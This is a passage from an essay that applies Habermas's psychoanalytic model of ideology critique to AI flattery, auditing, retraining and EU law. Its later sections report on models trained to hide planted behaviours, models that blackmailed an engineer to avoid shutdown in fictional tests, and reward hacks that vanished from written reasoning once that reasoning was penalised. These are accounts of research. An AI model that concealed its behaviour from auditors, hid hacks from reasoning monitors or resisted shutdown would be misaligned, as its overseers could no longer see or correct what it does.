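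The example of the firm illustrates the problem with suffering. The underpaid women may worry about their rent, but they don't connect the worry with the custom about salaries, so they have no reason to put up with a long and unpleasant inquiry into it. Habermas answered the charge indirectly in a 1986 interview. He said that the wish to be rid of needless repression belongs to the structure of human societies and isn't just a preference that some people happen to have. This expresses faith in the motive but doesn't supply the missing institution in which people could act on it.

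Gross tries to supply the rest. He thinks that people who want to free themselves from sexist language or biased prescribing must go through a process roughly like psychoanalytic working through, and must transfer their hopes and fears to leaders who, like the analyst, have authority without being authoritarian. His own example of Nazi Germany shows the danger in this, since millions of Germans transferred their hopes and fears to a leader and the result was the distortion Gross wants to cure. An analyst interprets the transference to the patient until the patient no longer needs it, but political leaders seldom explain to followers that the followers are treating them as parents.

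The consciousness-raising groups of the women's movement around 1970 are a better counterpart to therapy. Women met weekly in small groups, described their marriages and jobs, and found that troubles each had thought private were common to most of them. They often resisted the conclusions, but they were suffering enough to keep coming back, and no one had to act as the therapist. This answers McCarthy's objection for small groups whose members share a complaint. It doesn't help much with the drug company's doctors, who are comfortable and don't have suffering to motivate them.

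### A yes that proves little

Adolf Grünbaum, a philosopher of science, devoted the opening part of *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984) to Habermas. He first criticised the patient's role as judge. The claim that a childhood quarrel made a man miss deadlines is causal, and people are often wrong about what causes their own behaviour. The man may therefore sincerely confirm a false story. After months with an analyst whom he admires and who expects a certain kind of memory, he may even produce one, and his agreement would then be the product of suggestion.

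Freud knew of the danger of suggestion, and argued in 1917 that a patient's conflicts resolve only if the ideas the analyst gives him correspond to something real in him. A lasting cure would then be evidence that suggestion was not responsible. Grünbaum called this the tally argument and thought it failed, because some neurotic patients recover without treatment and others recover under therapies based on quite different theories. The man with the deadlines, for example, might improve because somebody listened to him twice a week.

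Grünbaum also rejected the idea that insight dissolves a causal connection. If a repressed motive causes a symptom, we should expect the symptom to go away when the repression ends, so its disappearance doesn't show that the connection has dissolved. Similarly, a person can cure a headache by leaving a stuffy room without suspending any causal law.

This is correct, but Habermas loses little by conceding it. He needs only the claim that the motive stops controlling the patient when the patient can state it, and Grünbaum makes the same claim in plainer words. The objection about suggestion is more serious. Habermas did require more than the patient's agreement, since the patient also has to recover his history and live differently. But a patient could do both under the influence of a story that is helpful but not true.

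Critique of ideology has an advantage here over therapy, because the critic can often check the cause without asking the people concerned. The payroll shows whether the firm underpays women. If the pay gap does not exist, the explanation is wrong even if every member of staff found it illuminating. The assent of those affected then settles a separate question, whether they now understand their situation and want to change it. Habermas's table of tasks allows these questions to be separated, whereas in his account of therapy the same person settles both. Discussion among many people also helps against suggestion, provided that some of them dislike the theory, since a group of the critic's admirers would accept almost any explanation.

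### Insight without change

In therapy, insight can be most of the cure because the disturbance is in the patient. The doctor's insight would not change the conditions that influence her and her colleagues. Even if she saw how the company had influenced her and felt acutely uncomfortable about it, her appointments would still be too short for an argument with a patient who has seen the advertisement, the company would still pay for much of the research, and next year's graduates would receive the same invitations.

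Gross concludes that critique can reveal the institutions behind a distortion, but only social and political action can change them. Unless power is redistributed, he expects the distortion either to continue, as in drug promotion, or to disappear from the language while the conduct behind it remains, as he thinks may have happened with sexist expressions. Citizens of a democracy can organise, lobby, protest and vote, but he sees no remedy short of violence under a totalitarian regime.

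Habermas would have agreed that action is needed, since he made it a separate task. Gross's argument counts mainly against the therapeutic model, which suggests to readers that the work is finished once people understand. Gross also thinks Habermas relied too heavily on reasons. People hold distorted convictions with passion, and a critic who appeals only to logic leaves that passion unchanged. His example is Klemperer's conversation with the pharmacist, who liked Klemperer. Gross suggests that Klemperer might have turned her friendship into compassion for his own plight, then led her to feel for other Jews the regime was persecuting.

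This suggestion is humane, but it brings back a problem that Habermas wanted to avoid. A speaker who arouses feelings to change a listener's mind comes close to acting strategically, and if he hides that purpose he is manipulating her. Klemperer could have told the pharmacist that he was a Jew and asked her to think of him when she spoke of Jews. She could have examined and answered this open appeal to feeling, but his life would then have depended on what she did.

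### From the couch to public procedures

Habermas had begun to revise the model before McCarthy and Grünbaum published their criticisms. In a 1973 postscript to *Knowledge and Human Interests*, he admitted that he had used "reflection" for two different activities. One is reconstruction, which makes explicit the rules that every competent person already follows. A linguist who writes down the grammar of English reconstructs what English speakers know how to do, and they go on speaking as before. The other is self-critique, in which a particular person or group uncovers an illusion about itself. Self-critique changes the people who carry it out, as in the case of the man with the deadlines.

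The distinction let Habermas derive the standards of criticism from reconstruction instead of therapy, because anyone who speaks in order to reach an understanding, neurotic or not, already vouches for truth, rightness and sincerity. Micaloni reaches roughly the same conclusion, arguing that the analyst's conversation with the patient is too unusual to transfer to institutions, so it can assist social criticism but can't be its basis.

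In *The Tasks of a Critical Theory of Society*, the closing chapter of *The Theory of Communicative Action*, Habermas explains why the older critique of ideology had failed. Horkheimer, Adorno and Marcuse had measured society against ideals that the middle class professed, such as freedom and happiness for all, and had expected history to realise them. When they came to believe that the economy and the state had absorbed culture too, they had no standard left. Habermas therefore starts from the structures of understanding that competent members of modern societies know intuitively, and accepts that he cannot then judge whole cultures and ways of life.

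Habermas also changed his diagnosis. In the 1981 book, the typical harm of modern societies is the colonisation of the lifeworld, in which the economy and the bureaucracy, which he called systems, intrude on areas of life that depend on talk. He even revised his view of the family. Economic demands used to creep into families through systematically distorted communication, he writes, but now they come openly, from outside. For example, a father whose shifts leave him no evenings with his children knows that his job is the reason.

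An interpreter can do little for this father, who needs different working hours, so Habermas's remedies became legal and political. In the second-to-last chapter he discusses German law on schools and families, and recommends that the people concerned settle more of their conflicts by discussion and leave fewer to judges and officials. *Between Facts and Norms* (1992) extends this to democracy as a whole. In it, he argues that legal and moral rules are valid only if everyone they affect could agree to them in a rational discussion, and that a state should be built so that real discussions can influence its laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the formal part of this public sphere consists of parliaments, courts and similar bodies, which follow strict rules. The informal part is the "wild" talk everywhere else, in which people first notice that something is a problem.

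Ordinary people do the criticising here, so no doctor is needed. Susen's *Remarks on the Concept of Critique in Habermasian Thought* (2010) quotes Habermas as saying that once theorists credit the people they study with the capacity for mutual criticism, "we lose our privileged position as observers". This is Habermas's most complete answer to Gadamer.

However, a fair procedure guarantees only that people may speak. If the firm holds a monthly meeting where everyone can raise any subject, the custom about salaries will still stop the staff from raising pay. They will discuss the canteen, and the minutes will record general satisfaction. Habermas relied on the informal public to find what the formal one overlooks, and the American philosopher Nancy Fraser showed how this can work. Most people, she pointed out, once regarded violence between spouses as a private matter. Feminists developed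 a different view in their own journals, meetings and refuges, and then forced the wider public to discuss it. Habermas adopted the example, but it also shows that the procedures didn't uncover the problem by themselves. A minority first had to spend years working out among themselves a description of it that the majority lacked.

Scholars disagree about how much of the original remedy Habermas kept. Gross maintains that he never weakened his commitment to the comparison with therapy, while Kaplon reports that Freud almost vanished from Habermas's writings after the mid-1970s. There is evidence for both views. In 1981 Habermas still used systematically distorted communication to explain how people become mentally ill, and in 1986 he still defended the interest in emancipation. He kept the concept of distorted communication and the goal of emancipation, but stopped recommending the analyst's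 procedure as the way for a society to reach that goal.

### Back to the analyst

Some later theorists regret this. The German philosopher Robin Celikates returned to psychoanalysis in *Critique as Social Practice* (published in German in 2009) to find a position between two views of ordinary people. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu held that social scientists have to break with what people believe about themselves. Other sociologists replied that people criticise their own society as well as scholars do. Celikates agrees that everybody has the capacity to criticise but argues that social conditions can keep people from developing or using it. The critic's job is to identify those conditions, and the resulting account has to hold up in dialogue with the people it describes.

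This improves on the original model in one respect. The critic now claims only that something is stopping people from finding out what they really want, not that he knows what they want, and the narrower claim is often easier to check. In the firm, he could point to a contract clause that forbids employees to disclose their pay. Grünbaum's worry remains, however, when the obstacle is a habit of thought and the dialogue is the only evidence for it.

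Allen (2016), in *Psychoanalysis and the Methodology of Critique*, criticizes Habermas's account for a different reason, its emphasis on interpretation and rational insight. Freud distinguished between ideas in the form of words and ideas in the form of things, such as images, and placed only the second kind in the unconscious. Habermas rejected the distinction because he held that the analyst can translate everything unconscious into language. Allen grants that Habermas discussed transference and working through, and knew that patients have to dissolve their resistance emotionally as well as understand it. In *Critique on the Couch* (2020), she draws on the psychoanalyst Melanie Klein to argue for a less rationalist picture of the person.

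If she is right, step 2 of the procedure matters more than Habermas thought, and step 4 matters less. The man with the deadlines may never have had words for some of what he felt when his father raised his voice, in which case translation cannot recover them. He may first have to lose his temper with the analyst, and find her still there at the next appointment, before any explanation of his anger means much to him.

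## What would that remedy mean for a trained model?

A model's developers know what they trained it on and can train copies of it differently. If the model keeps telling patients that they know their bodies best, the developers can look for the cause, remove it and see whether the answers improve. Habermas's procedure also requires the speaker to recognise the explanation as true of herself and to change because she has understood it.

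### Looking for the cause

Flattery is easy to find when somebody looks for it, but an auditor seldom knows in advance what is wrong with a model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well a language model acting as an auditor does without that knowledge. They made 56 altered copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, and gave each copy one of 14 behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user, self-promotion or opposition to AI regulation. They instilled the behaviour with sample conversations or invented documents, then trained the copy not to admit it.

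Unlike the experiments on introspection, this study started with a model that could describe its own conduct and then trained the description away. Before that training, copies trained on documents admitted their behaviour in about 51% of test prompts, and copies trained on conversations in about 9%. After the more effective of two kinds of training against admission, the rates fell to about 2% and 1%, but the copies still behaved as before, much as Habermas's angry boy kept up his conduct after losing the words for it.

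The information was still there, however. The auditor's best tools got the model to write something other than an assistant's replies, such as a continuation of a plain text or made-up messages from users. One copy flattered only people who worked at Anthropic, so ordinary questions did not reveal the flattery. When the auditor had it make up users' messages, it wrote "I am a researcher from Anthropic, studying AI systems". When the auditor sent such messages back, it responded with flattery. Habermas's analyst does something similar when she lets the patient say whatever comes into his head instead of questioning him about his motives.

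The auditor identified the behaviour about 37% of the time using conversation alone, and a little more than half the time with the best tools. Constant flattery was among the easiest behaviours to detect, and flattery reserved for certain people was among the hardest. The auditor could submit up to ten guesses and succeeded if one was right, so even a success could leave a developer with nine false leads. Some tools also produced signs of faults that the model did not have. The researchers could tell because they had planted the real fault. An auditor of a commercial model does not know the fault in advance and may find what she expects to find, which is close to Grünbaum's complaint about analysts.

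An auditor who has found the habit has still not found its cause. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for the cause of a different fault. In fictional tests in 2025, models from several companies blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, considered three explanations for the behaviour of its Claude 4 models:

- The training meant to make the models behave well had accidentally rewarded such conduct.
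- Training for other abilities had spilled over.
- The safety training consisted almost entirely of chats and did not cover a model acting on its own. In that situation the model fell back on its basic training text, which includes a good deal of science fiction about rogue machines.

They settled mainly on the last. Claude misbehaved more when the story gave the AI another name, which suggests that the safety training had attached good conduct to the character "Claude". Further training on invented stories about decent AIs reduced the misbehaviour, although the stories did not mention blackmail. The improvement also survived later reinforcement learning, which would be unexpected if reinforcement learning had caused the problem.

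Developers have an advantage over analysts here because they can change a model's training and observe the result, whereas nobody can give the man who misses his manager's deadlines a different father. But a successful intervention does not prove the diagnosis. Training a model on stories about decent behavior might reduce blackmail whatever had caused it, just as aspirin relieves headaches that were not caused by a lack of aspirin. Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, may help to narrow down the causes. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research from mid-2026, describes one tool for finding training data that may have caused a behavior, and recommends using it to suggest hypotheses to check independently.

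### Punishing the words

The boy's father punished the words but did nothing about the anger. Google did something like this by accident, in a small training run that was not part of any released model, when it applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or "reward hack", earns the reward without doing the task, as when a program passes its tests but does not work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, and Cheng (2026) reproduces the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, words connected with such hacks became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while solution features that usually indicate a hack became 26% more common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

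Suppose that the number of hacks grew in step with those features. Then for every 100 hacks at the start:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

On this estimate, unmentioned hacks quadrupled, while the number openly mentioned in the reasoning fell by only a tenth. The 61% drop is in the number of words, so much of it must come from the model writing less about each hack, or less about hacks it considered but did not carry out. In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, the amount the model wrote about hacks hardly changed, so the penalty is the likely cause.

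This is the closest thing to repression in the evidence so far. At first the model usually wrote down what it was doing, and training removed many of these mentions without removing the behavior. But Habermas's patient loses access to his own motive, and the Google figures cannot show that the model did. It may only have learned not to mention what it was doing. The difference hardly matters to someone who supervises the model by reading its written reasoning, since the evidence is gone either way.

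Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. An analyst follows the same rule when she lets the patient say embarrassing things without penalty. The rule also applies to flattery. If a model writes "the user seems to want reassurance" in its reasoning and then reassures him, developers should penalise the answer but not the reasoning.

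### Training on cases and training on reasons

Penalising the answer has its own difficulty, because the correction may not carry over to other situations. A developer could train a model on thousands of examples of patients who have stopped taking their tablets. The model might then correct the next such patient but still tell a man who has insulted his brother that he was right.

Kutasov and colleagues measured this with the blackmail problem. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in three invented scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time. They then trained copies of the model on different material and repeated the tests. The amounts of training material are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

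| Training material | Amount | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| The model refuses a similar temptation | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The model refuses and works through its ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| The model advises a *user* who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |
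| The same kind of advice, without a final rewriting | not stated | 19% |

The second row is surprising because the examples had little effect, even though every one showed the right conduct in a situation much like the test. To get the reasons, the researchers told a model, for instance, to be open about its values and uncertainty, then trained on its replies without the instruction. The advice to users achieved the most with the least text, although the model itself faced no temptation in those conversations.

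It also carried over better. Training directly on cases like the tests improved the test scores but not the results of separate, broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. *AI Safety at the Frontier* adds that developers no longer learn much from a test once they have trained against it. Similarly, if the man with the deadlines set an alarm for his manager's reports, he would hand them in on time, but his colleagues would lose the one sign that something was wrong.

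The evidence that the reasons made the difference is weaker than the paper's title implies. The last step in producing the advice was to have Claude rewrite each reply to fit Anthropic's published statement of Claude's values, and without this step, misbehaviour returned to 19%. The rewriting may have added better reasons, but it may also have improved the replies in other ways. The three temptations are also very different from flattery, which nobody in the study tried to correct.

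The remedy has a more basic limit when it comes to flattery. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit rewards in training that encourages it. If developers taught a model why honest advice matters but kept rewarding it for thumbs-up ratings, the ratings could still teach it to flatter users. The developers also have to change the reward, and that decision is theirs, not the model's.

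### Is retraining a kind of insight?

A model that has learned to give reasons for honest advice, and gives honest advice in situations it never trained on, looks as if it has understood something. Kutasov and colleagues asked whether their models had only memorised Anthropic's statement of values. Models that recalled the document better also gave better answers to open questions about values and blackmailed less, so they had learned more than how to recite it.

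One of their findings is very close to Habermas's own criterion. After the training, models answered differently depending on whether researchers asked what *Claude* believes or what *you* believe. The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. An analyst would recognise this pattern in a patient who agrees that men with strict fathers often resent their managers but does not think this applies to him. The researchers explain the gap by saying that the model has not fully identified with the character it plays.

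Even without the gap, retraining would be hard to call insight. The man with the deadlines may find the analyst's conjecture false and reject it, and if he changes, it is because he has examined it. Training adjusts a model's weights whether the reasons in the text are good or bad, and whether or not the model has examined them. Human upbringing is partly like this, since children learn reasons long before they can judge them, but some later reject what they learned and can say why. A model may argue against its training in a conversation, but its weights stay the same until the company changes them.

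The model could also help write the reasons. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the statement of values used in this training, lists several Claude models among its contributors. The models may well have improved the text, but their contribution is weak evidence of assent, because Anthropic had already trained them towards its view of good character before it asked them. Freud worried that his suggestions had produced his patients' agreement, whereas a model's developers know that they produced its agreement, and roughly how.

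AuditBench shows that such testimony is poor evidence. Models with the same behaviour admitted to it often or almost never, depending on what the researchers had trained them to say about themselves. The procedure therefore can't rely on the patient's "yes", which leaves Habermas's requirement that the patient also live differently. Developers can check this by testing the model in situations far from its training, as Kutasov and colleagues did. A model that passes has received an effective correction from outside, and a correction that extends beyond the cases somebody thought of is a real gain.

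An experiment could come closer to separating insight from suggestion. Without retraining a flattering model or giving it any instruction, researchers could tell it that raters had slightly preferred reassuring answers, then ask about subjects the explanation left out. They could tell another copy something false, such as that raters had preferred harsh answers. If each copy simply moved away from whatever it was told about itself, the explanation would be acting as a hint about how to behave. If the second copy compared the false story with its own answers and rejected it, it would be doing what the man with the deadlines does when he tests a conjecture against his own conduct.

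### What users can accept or refuse

Since the model's assent proves so little, people must decide whether to accept the diagnosis. Users are the obvious candidates, because the answers steer them and they can reflect in the full sense.

Disclosure is the simplest measure. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to an AI. This keeps people from mistaking an AI for a human, but in the experiment on imagined quarrels, a reply influenced people just as much when they thought an AI had written it, and warnings about a slanted writing assistant did not reduce its effect. A notice that an assistant may be biased gives users nothing to examine. It would be more useful for them to know what OpenAI disclosed in May 2025, that a signal based on thumbs-up ratings had favoured agreement. A user who knows this can ask whether he got a piece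 of advice because it was right or because people like him approved of it.

The patient can't settle the question by asking the model, because its explanation may omit the cause of its advice. Objecting may not help either, since a sycophantic model tends to give way. If he says the advice seems too easy, it will agree and make it stricter, and if he says it is too strict, it will agree with that too. He learns nothing about his blood pressure from either exchange, so a right to contest an answer is useful only if the other side can refuse to yield.

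A user can ask a question without revealing which answer he hopes for, present his own conduct as somebody else's, or ask for the best case against him. A company could build these habits into its product, for instance by offering two answers written from opposite starting points. These methods work only for users who want to know the truth, because the patient looking for permission would read both answers and accept the one he liked.

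The other way to contest an answer is to take it to someone who can change the system. Under the AI Act, anyone with grounds to think that an AI system breaks the Act's prohibitions may complain to the national authority that supervises the market. But a complaint about one flattering answer will rarely seem serious, because the steering shows up in a pattern across many users, which the company can see but an individual user can't.

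### Who decides what a model should aim at

The pattern comes partly from the aims that developers choose, so a remedy in the spirit of the later Habermas would open those aims to discussion by the people they affect. At present, companies set them. *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes Claude's constitution as that of a privately governed community consisting of one AI system. The constitution ranks Anthropic first, then the businesses that build products on Claude, then users, and gives final authority to Anthropic's own decision-making processes. The public can read and criticise this document, which it cannot do with most reward signals, but Anthropic does not need the critics' agreement.

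Anthropic had tried something more open in 2023, in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Together with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, it invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The organisers turned the widely supported proposals into a constitution and trained a small model on it. About half of the public constitution's content overlapped with Anthropic's own, but it put more weight on objectivity and impartiality. The resulting model was about as good at mathematics and language as one trained on Anthropic's version, and showed less social bias on a standard test.

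So public input is technically possible and need not ruin the product. It is less clear from the experiment how much the public decided, because the organisers chose whom to invite, sorted the proposals, merged similar ones and rewrote the result in the form that training requires. Steps like these are unavoidable, but the organisers who took them had a stake in the outcome.

The decisions that matter for flattery are also too detailed to settle by a vote on principles. Most people would agree that an assistant should be supportive and honest. But whether it reassures the patient without his tablets may depend on whether user feedback makes up a fifth or two-fifths of the reward, and no principle determines that share. The public could instead require developers to pass a test, for example that the model corrects a dangerous medical mistake equally often whatever the user hopes to hear. Developers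 would still choose the reward weights, and the public could check the result.

A vote can also approve the distortion. In April 2025 a representative sample of the public would probably have voted for a supportive assistant. Feminist groups changed the public's view of violence between spouses. The equivalent here would be groups with a specific complaint, such as doctors who see patients a chatbot has advised badly, or families of people whose delusions a chatbot encouraged, working out what went wrong before anyone votes.

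### A consensus drafted by a machine

Discussion among thousands of people is slow, and a model could help to organise it. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, described such a system in the journal *Science*. They called it the Habermas Machine. It works in small groups, as follows:

1. Each member privately writes an opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
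2. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common view.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks a winner from these predicted rankings.
4. The members criticise the winning statement, and the system produces a revised one.

In the experiments, which involved more than 5,000 people in Britain, members preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. Their opinions were also less divided after the process.

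The procedure has some features of Habermas's ideal speech situation. A shy member's opinion counts as much as a confident one's, nobody can interrupt, and no participant has power over another's job. In the firm where staff think it rude to discuss their pay, they might write things for such a system that they would never say at the monthly meeting.

But the second model is a reward model of the kind used in preference training, and it selects the statement that people are most likely to endorse. A writer can get five people to endorse a statement by finding a reason they share or by leaving out whatever divides them, and a prediction of endorsement rewards both equally. The father who announced an agreement about the family shop also found wording that nobody at the table rejected. Agreement produced by omission would be a pseudo-consensus in Habermas's sense. The fall in disagreement would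 not reveal it, since people would end up closer together whether they understood one another better or a smooth text had steered them.

The round of criticism is the best answer to this. A member who notices that the draft avoids the real issue can say so, and the researchers found that the revised statements gave weight to minority views. A human mediator can leave things out too. The safeguard fails when nobody in the group thinks of the missing point, which is the case that interested Habermas. The members also address only the system and never have to answer one another's objections. They can therefore agree without having given each other any reasons, which in Habermas's terms means only that each has accepted a text.

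One could test a machine-drafted consensus by showing the members, after they have endorsed it, all the original opinions and a list of what the statement leaves out, and then asking whether they still endorse it. If they do, their agreement doesn't depend on being unaware of the omissions. The test would be especially important if a company used such a system to decide how to train its next model, because a model selected for pleasing people would then be drafting the instructions on how far models should please people.

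### Prohibition

The usual remedy for manipulation is to forbid it by law and punish the manipulator, which is possible because she knows what she is doing. Habermas himself excluded opponents from the therapeutic model. A regulator and a company with growth targets are more like a union and its employer than an analyst and her patient, and a fine works whether or not the company accepts the diagnosis. But it is unclear whether a prohibition can cover steering that nobody intended.

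The EU tried to write one that does. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act prohibits an AI practice if four conditions hold together:

1. A company puts an AI system on the market or into service, or somebody uses it.
2. The system employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the "objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide differently than they otherwise would.
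4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and only systems intended to change behaviour. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the reference to "effect" came in during the negotiations. So an effect without intention is clearly enough for the third condition.

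The second condition is more awkward, because "purposefully manipulative" seems to require that somebody have a purpose. In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission nevertheless applies the prohibition to systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". Its examples include a system that picks up manipulative techniques because its training data contain many of them, for which it cites Carroll and colleagues' survey of manipulation by AI, and a system whose techniques succeed in gaming the feedback of human raters. The Commission also attributes the purpose to the system, which may have implicit objectives that nobody programmed. For "deceptive" techniques, it requires only that false or misleading information has the objective or the effect of deceiving people.

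The Commission's reading is broad, and a court may not follow it. According to the guidelines, authorities should interpret the prohibitions narrowly because they carry the highest fines in the Act, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A defendant could argue that finding a purpose in a statistical by-product of training is not a narrow interpretation. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

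The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2025. The guidelines have been available in all official EU languages since 29 July 2025. About a year after the prohibition took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any enforcement of the Act's prohibitions. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, came into force on 27 July 2026. It added new prohibitions to Article 5, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, says these apply from 2 December 2026 and notes that the 2025 guidelines do not cover them. The older prohibitions, including the one on manipulation, remain in force.

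Suppose the patient stays off his tablets after the model praises his judgement, and then has a stroke. A stroke is significant harm, and the guidelines give the rather similar example of a well-being chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities and encourages them to exercise dangerously without rest or water. The Commission says this would be illegal even if the provider had not intended it. Causation would be harder to show in the patient's case, because he had already stopped taking the tablets when he asked the model. A lawyer would have to argue that he would have started taking them again if the model had told him to.

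The company's main defence would be that the manipulation was "merely incidental". Under the guidelines, this defence works only if the provider has taken appropriate measures against harm that was reasonably likely. The guidelines treat a chatbot's false statements in a similar way, and are less lenient in sensitive areas such as health. The test is therefore whether the company could have foreseen the harm and what it did about it, and its sincerity hardly matters. This is much closer to Klenk's idea of negligent influence than to a manipulator with a secret plan. It also gives a self-deceived company a reason to examine itself. After its own account of May 2025, OpenAI could hardly claim that it had not foreseen flattery.

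The Google episode shows a weakness in the rule. If authorities judged a company by how rarely its models' written reasoning mentions influencing the user, the company could satisfy them by training its models to leave out the mentions. The Commission shows some awareness of this danger, since its list of deceptive techniques includes a system behaving well only during evaluation. Authorities would have to examine how the answers affect people.

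Even with the right evidence, most trained steering would not meet the Act's threshold, which requires both a substantial impairment of a person's decision and significant harm. The guidelines mainly discuss physical, psychological and financial harms. A writer whose opinion shifted after she used a slanted writing assistant could hardly show that the shift had harmed her. Across millions of people, such shifts might decide an election, but a rule based on harm to particular people would do little to address that effect.
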